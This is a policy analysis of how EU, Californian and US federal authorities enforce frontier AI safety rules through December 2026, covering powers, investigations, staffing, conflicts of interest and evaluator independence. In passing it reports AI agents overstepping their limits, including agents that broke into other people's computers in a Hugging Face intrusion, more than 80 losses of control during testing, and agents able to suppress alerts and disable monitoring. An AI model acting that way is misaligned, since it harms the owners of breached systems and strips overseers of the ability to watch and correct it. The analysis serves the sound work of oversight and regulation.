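Reporting rules achieve little if the authority receiving the reports never acts on them. For frontier AI, the authorities that matter most are the European Commission's AI Office, California's Attorney General and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). All three began formally questioning developers in the second half of 2026, and California has gone to court. As of early December, none appears to have fined a frontier developer over the year's incidents or obtained an order against one.

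### Who may act, and who could make them

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate. The Office may demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it may evaluate the model, with access to the source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it may require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

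These powers are discretionary, and few outsiders can even file a formal complaint. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, the Office's general complaint tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Only companies that build AI systems on a model can complain that its developer has broken those duties. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to a systemic risk, but the Office decides whether to evaluate the model. A court that followed the Star Fruit judgment would not order the Commission to open a case. That judgment concerned action against a member state, so applying it to AI developers is an analogy.

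The EU has given the public more power to enforce its ban on AI systems that make non-consensual nudes. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that people can go directly to court to enforce the ban, which took effect on 2 December.

In California, only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53, though others can ask him to act. In an earlier matter, a coalition of more than 50 organisations urged him to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta is elected, so voters have more influence over his choices than judges do.

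The FTC enforces general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. After *Heckler*, a federal court would normally decline to review its decision not to act against a company. But developers can sue to stop an authority from acting. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's AI company sued to block a California law that makes developers disclose their training data. An official can therefore usually avoid a lawsuit by not enforcing such a law.

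Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no statutory power to penalise anyone. If it finds a dangerous model, it can warn the developer, ministers or the public.

### The record to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding, and a developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

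On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not know how many there had been or which had affected Europe.

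If a developer knew of a serious incident and did not report it, the developer broke a mandatory duty and the Office has a case to pursue. Virkkunen gave a more innocent explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Some of the incidents may also fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Virkkunen added that information requests always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later.

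The first public test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026). The state's justice department told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not appear to have announced one since.

Bonta moved faster after the Hugging Face intrusion. He announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its heading, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices in any industry, so Bonta could challenge OpenAI's testing and its public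 assurances about safety without first proving that the intrusion was a "critical safety incident". SB 53's narrow definitions are therefore less of an obstacle to punishing an incident, though they still limit what developers have to report.

The older law carries small penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI has told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

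80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Even so, the state's other requests probably pose a greater risk to OpenAI. The state wants the court to order changes to how the company operates and to take any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

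The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on incidents, safeguards and marketing. Some other states have used general laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued to OpenAI in August, rests on a law against deceptive trade practices. Florida's attorney general asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Because so many US authorities can act separately, inaction by one does less damage than in the EU, where only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

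Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the AI Office will fail. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also said in advance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That partly excuses a slow start, but the Office has not said how long a dialogue may last.

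The Office may well end its first cases without fines. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as Ofwat accepted undertakings from water companies. Whether that counts as enforcement will depend on whether the developer commits to something others can check, such as monitoring every training run, or only promises to take monitoring seriously.

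### Staff and information

The AI Office's maximum fines are probably large enough to deter developers. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If it expected to save €100 million by skipping safety work, the fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying was above one in six. That chance is the weaker part of the deterrent, because it depends on the Office's staff and on what they can find out.

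Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Amendments to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, have increased the Office's workload by also making it responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and for those integrated into very large online platforms.

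In the EU, a lack of capacity at national authorities helped delay some of the rules they were meant to enforce. Countries had to name their AI authorities and contact points by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) gives delays in setting up these authorities as one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

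California may have enough lawyers and still lack information. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in early 2026 that his office was building its own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. But his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, in which the state objects that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The lawsuit should settle part of this dispute, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents.

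An authority may also ask for records that the developer does not have. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had found agents inside the company able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same problem. Carmakers and polluters have also withheld evidence from regulators, but they did not have to worry that their products would disable monitoring.

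### Governments with a stake in AI

California has a large financial stake in the AI companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta's office has pursued both safety and investment. When he announced the result of his talks over OpenAI's restructuring, he said he had secured safety concessions and a commitment that the company would stay in the state (the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

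He sued OpenAI a year later, so the state's financial interest did not prevent enforcement, though it may still affect what he accepts in a settlement. The Hugging Face intrusion was also sudden, embarrassing and famous, and in Leaver's model, officials are least likely to be lenient when the public would notice. A better test would be a breach of SB 53 that nobody outside the company had heard of, such as a missing risk assessment.

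The federal government has a more open conflict of interest. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Regulators cannot penalise a company for breaking such an accord. If a federal law replaced state duties with similar promises, California would lose SB 53 without gaining an enforceable replacement.

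The accord did not stop the FTC, which confirmed its investigation the next day. But Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force. The task force seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. The offshore drilling agency behind the Deepwater Horizon inquiry had a similar conflict. There is no evidence yet that Ferguson's second role has affected the investigation, so any prediction that it will is based on the analogy with that agency.

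The AI Office both promotes AI and polices it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists both "innovation and adoption" and the testing of models among the duties of the Office's new scientific adviser. Most of the leading developers are American, so Europe has less tax revenue to lose by fining them than California does. But a large fine could start a dispute with the US government.

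Secrecy makes all of these conflicts harder to judge. The Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions, and SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. Investigators have good reasons not to reveal a case too early, but outsiders cannot tell whether an authority is still building a case or has dropped it.

### Evaluators chosen by developers

Virkkunen says the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, and in August the Commission asked how they do this. A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned their auditors at random. The evaluator also needs the developer's permission to access the model, and may want the developer to choose it again.

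Nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluators skew their results, so this concern rests on an analogy with pollution auditors. There is some evidence against it. OpenAI commissioned and published an independent report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR published awkward findings about the agents' behaviour. Nonprofits that care about their reputation for independence may be harder to influence than firms that sell audits for a living. But those reports followed an intrusion that the whole industry was watching, so they are weak evidence about routine tests before a release.

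The AI Office can appoint its own experts, so it could recheck a developer's results. Christoph says this power is for cases where the information already gathered is insufficient or the scientific panel has raised an alert. The Office might therefore struggle to justify rechecking randomly chosen models, although rechecks probably did much to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Evaluators are also scarce, and the few people able to test a frontier model for the Office may also hope to work for its developer. Chinese cities used that kind of side business to win over their pollution monitors.

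Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify what developers declare about their computing power and test results. Assigning the next few hires to this verification seems better than having them send more questionnaires.

### Why AI may be easier to oversee

Frontier AI authorities would not face several of the problems that hindered other regulators. New York City did not know which employers used hiring software, and Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of heavily polluting plants to inspect. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they are well known, so an authority could assign a small team to each.

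AI agents also leave detailed records that can be searched later, whereas nobody can go back and sample last year's river water. OpenAI searched months of its agents' past activity and found incidents it had missed. An authority with access to those records could repeat the search, but it would need to know which activity the developer had not recorded, because the search would miss any incidents there.

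Employees can tell regulators where to look. The AI Office has opened a channel through which people who work with developers, including engineers and contractors, can send tips and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Bonta has also asked for tips. It is too early to know what these requests will produce, but AI researchers have been unusually willing to criticise their employers in public. Developers sometimes disclose incidents themselves, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

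State testing can also supply a rate, which incident reports cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent of each other, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 4.5% and 14.5%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a developer had halved the rate, the institute would need roughly 550 runs before the change and 550 after. A government could easily do this, because runs cost little compared with factory inspections.

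However, the institute depends on developers' cooperation, and a high rate of misbehaviour does not in itself break any law. The institute's results would be more useful if an authority that can impose penalties, such as the AI Office, could use them to decide which developer to investigate.

### The costs of strict enforcement

Strict enforcement could make developers less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the state is now using OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control in a lawsuit against the company. In the formula for self-reporting, a lawsuit like this raises R, what a developer loses by reporting. A rival that has kept similar incidents private may conclude that it is safer to keep doing so.

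The objection is weaker for this intrusion than for others. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Bonta is also suing over how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, and a developer should not be able to escape liability for either by confessing afterwards. The objection is stronger for incidents that only the developer could have found. Reducing penalties for prompt reporting would help in those cases, as long as a company that obstructs the investigation loses the reduction.

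Enforcement can also favour the largest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue. The EU's maximum fine adds to this advantage because it is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, so the Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €50 million up to 30% of it, but Google's parent company only up to 3%. The Commission can avoid this imbalance by fining small developers less than the maximum. It can also start with the companies whose agents have already broken into other people's computers, none of which is small.
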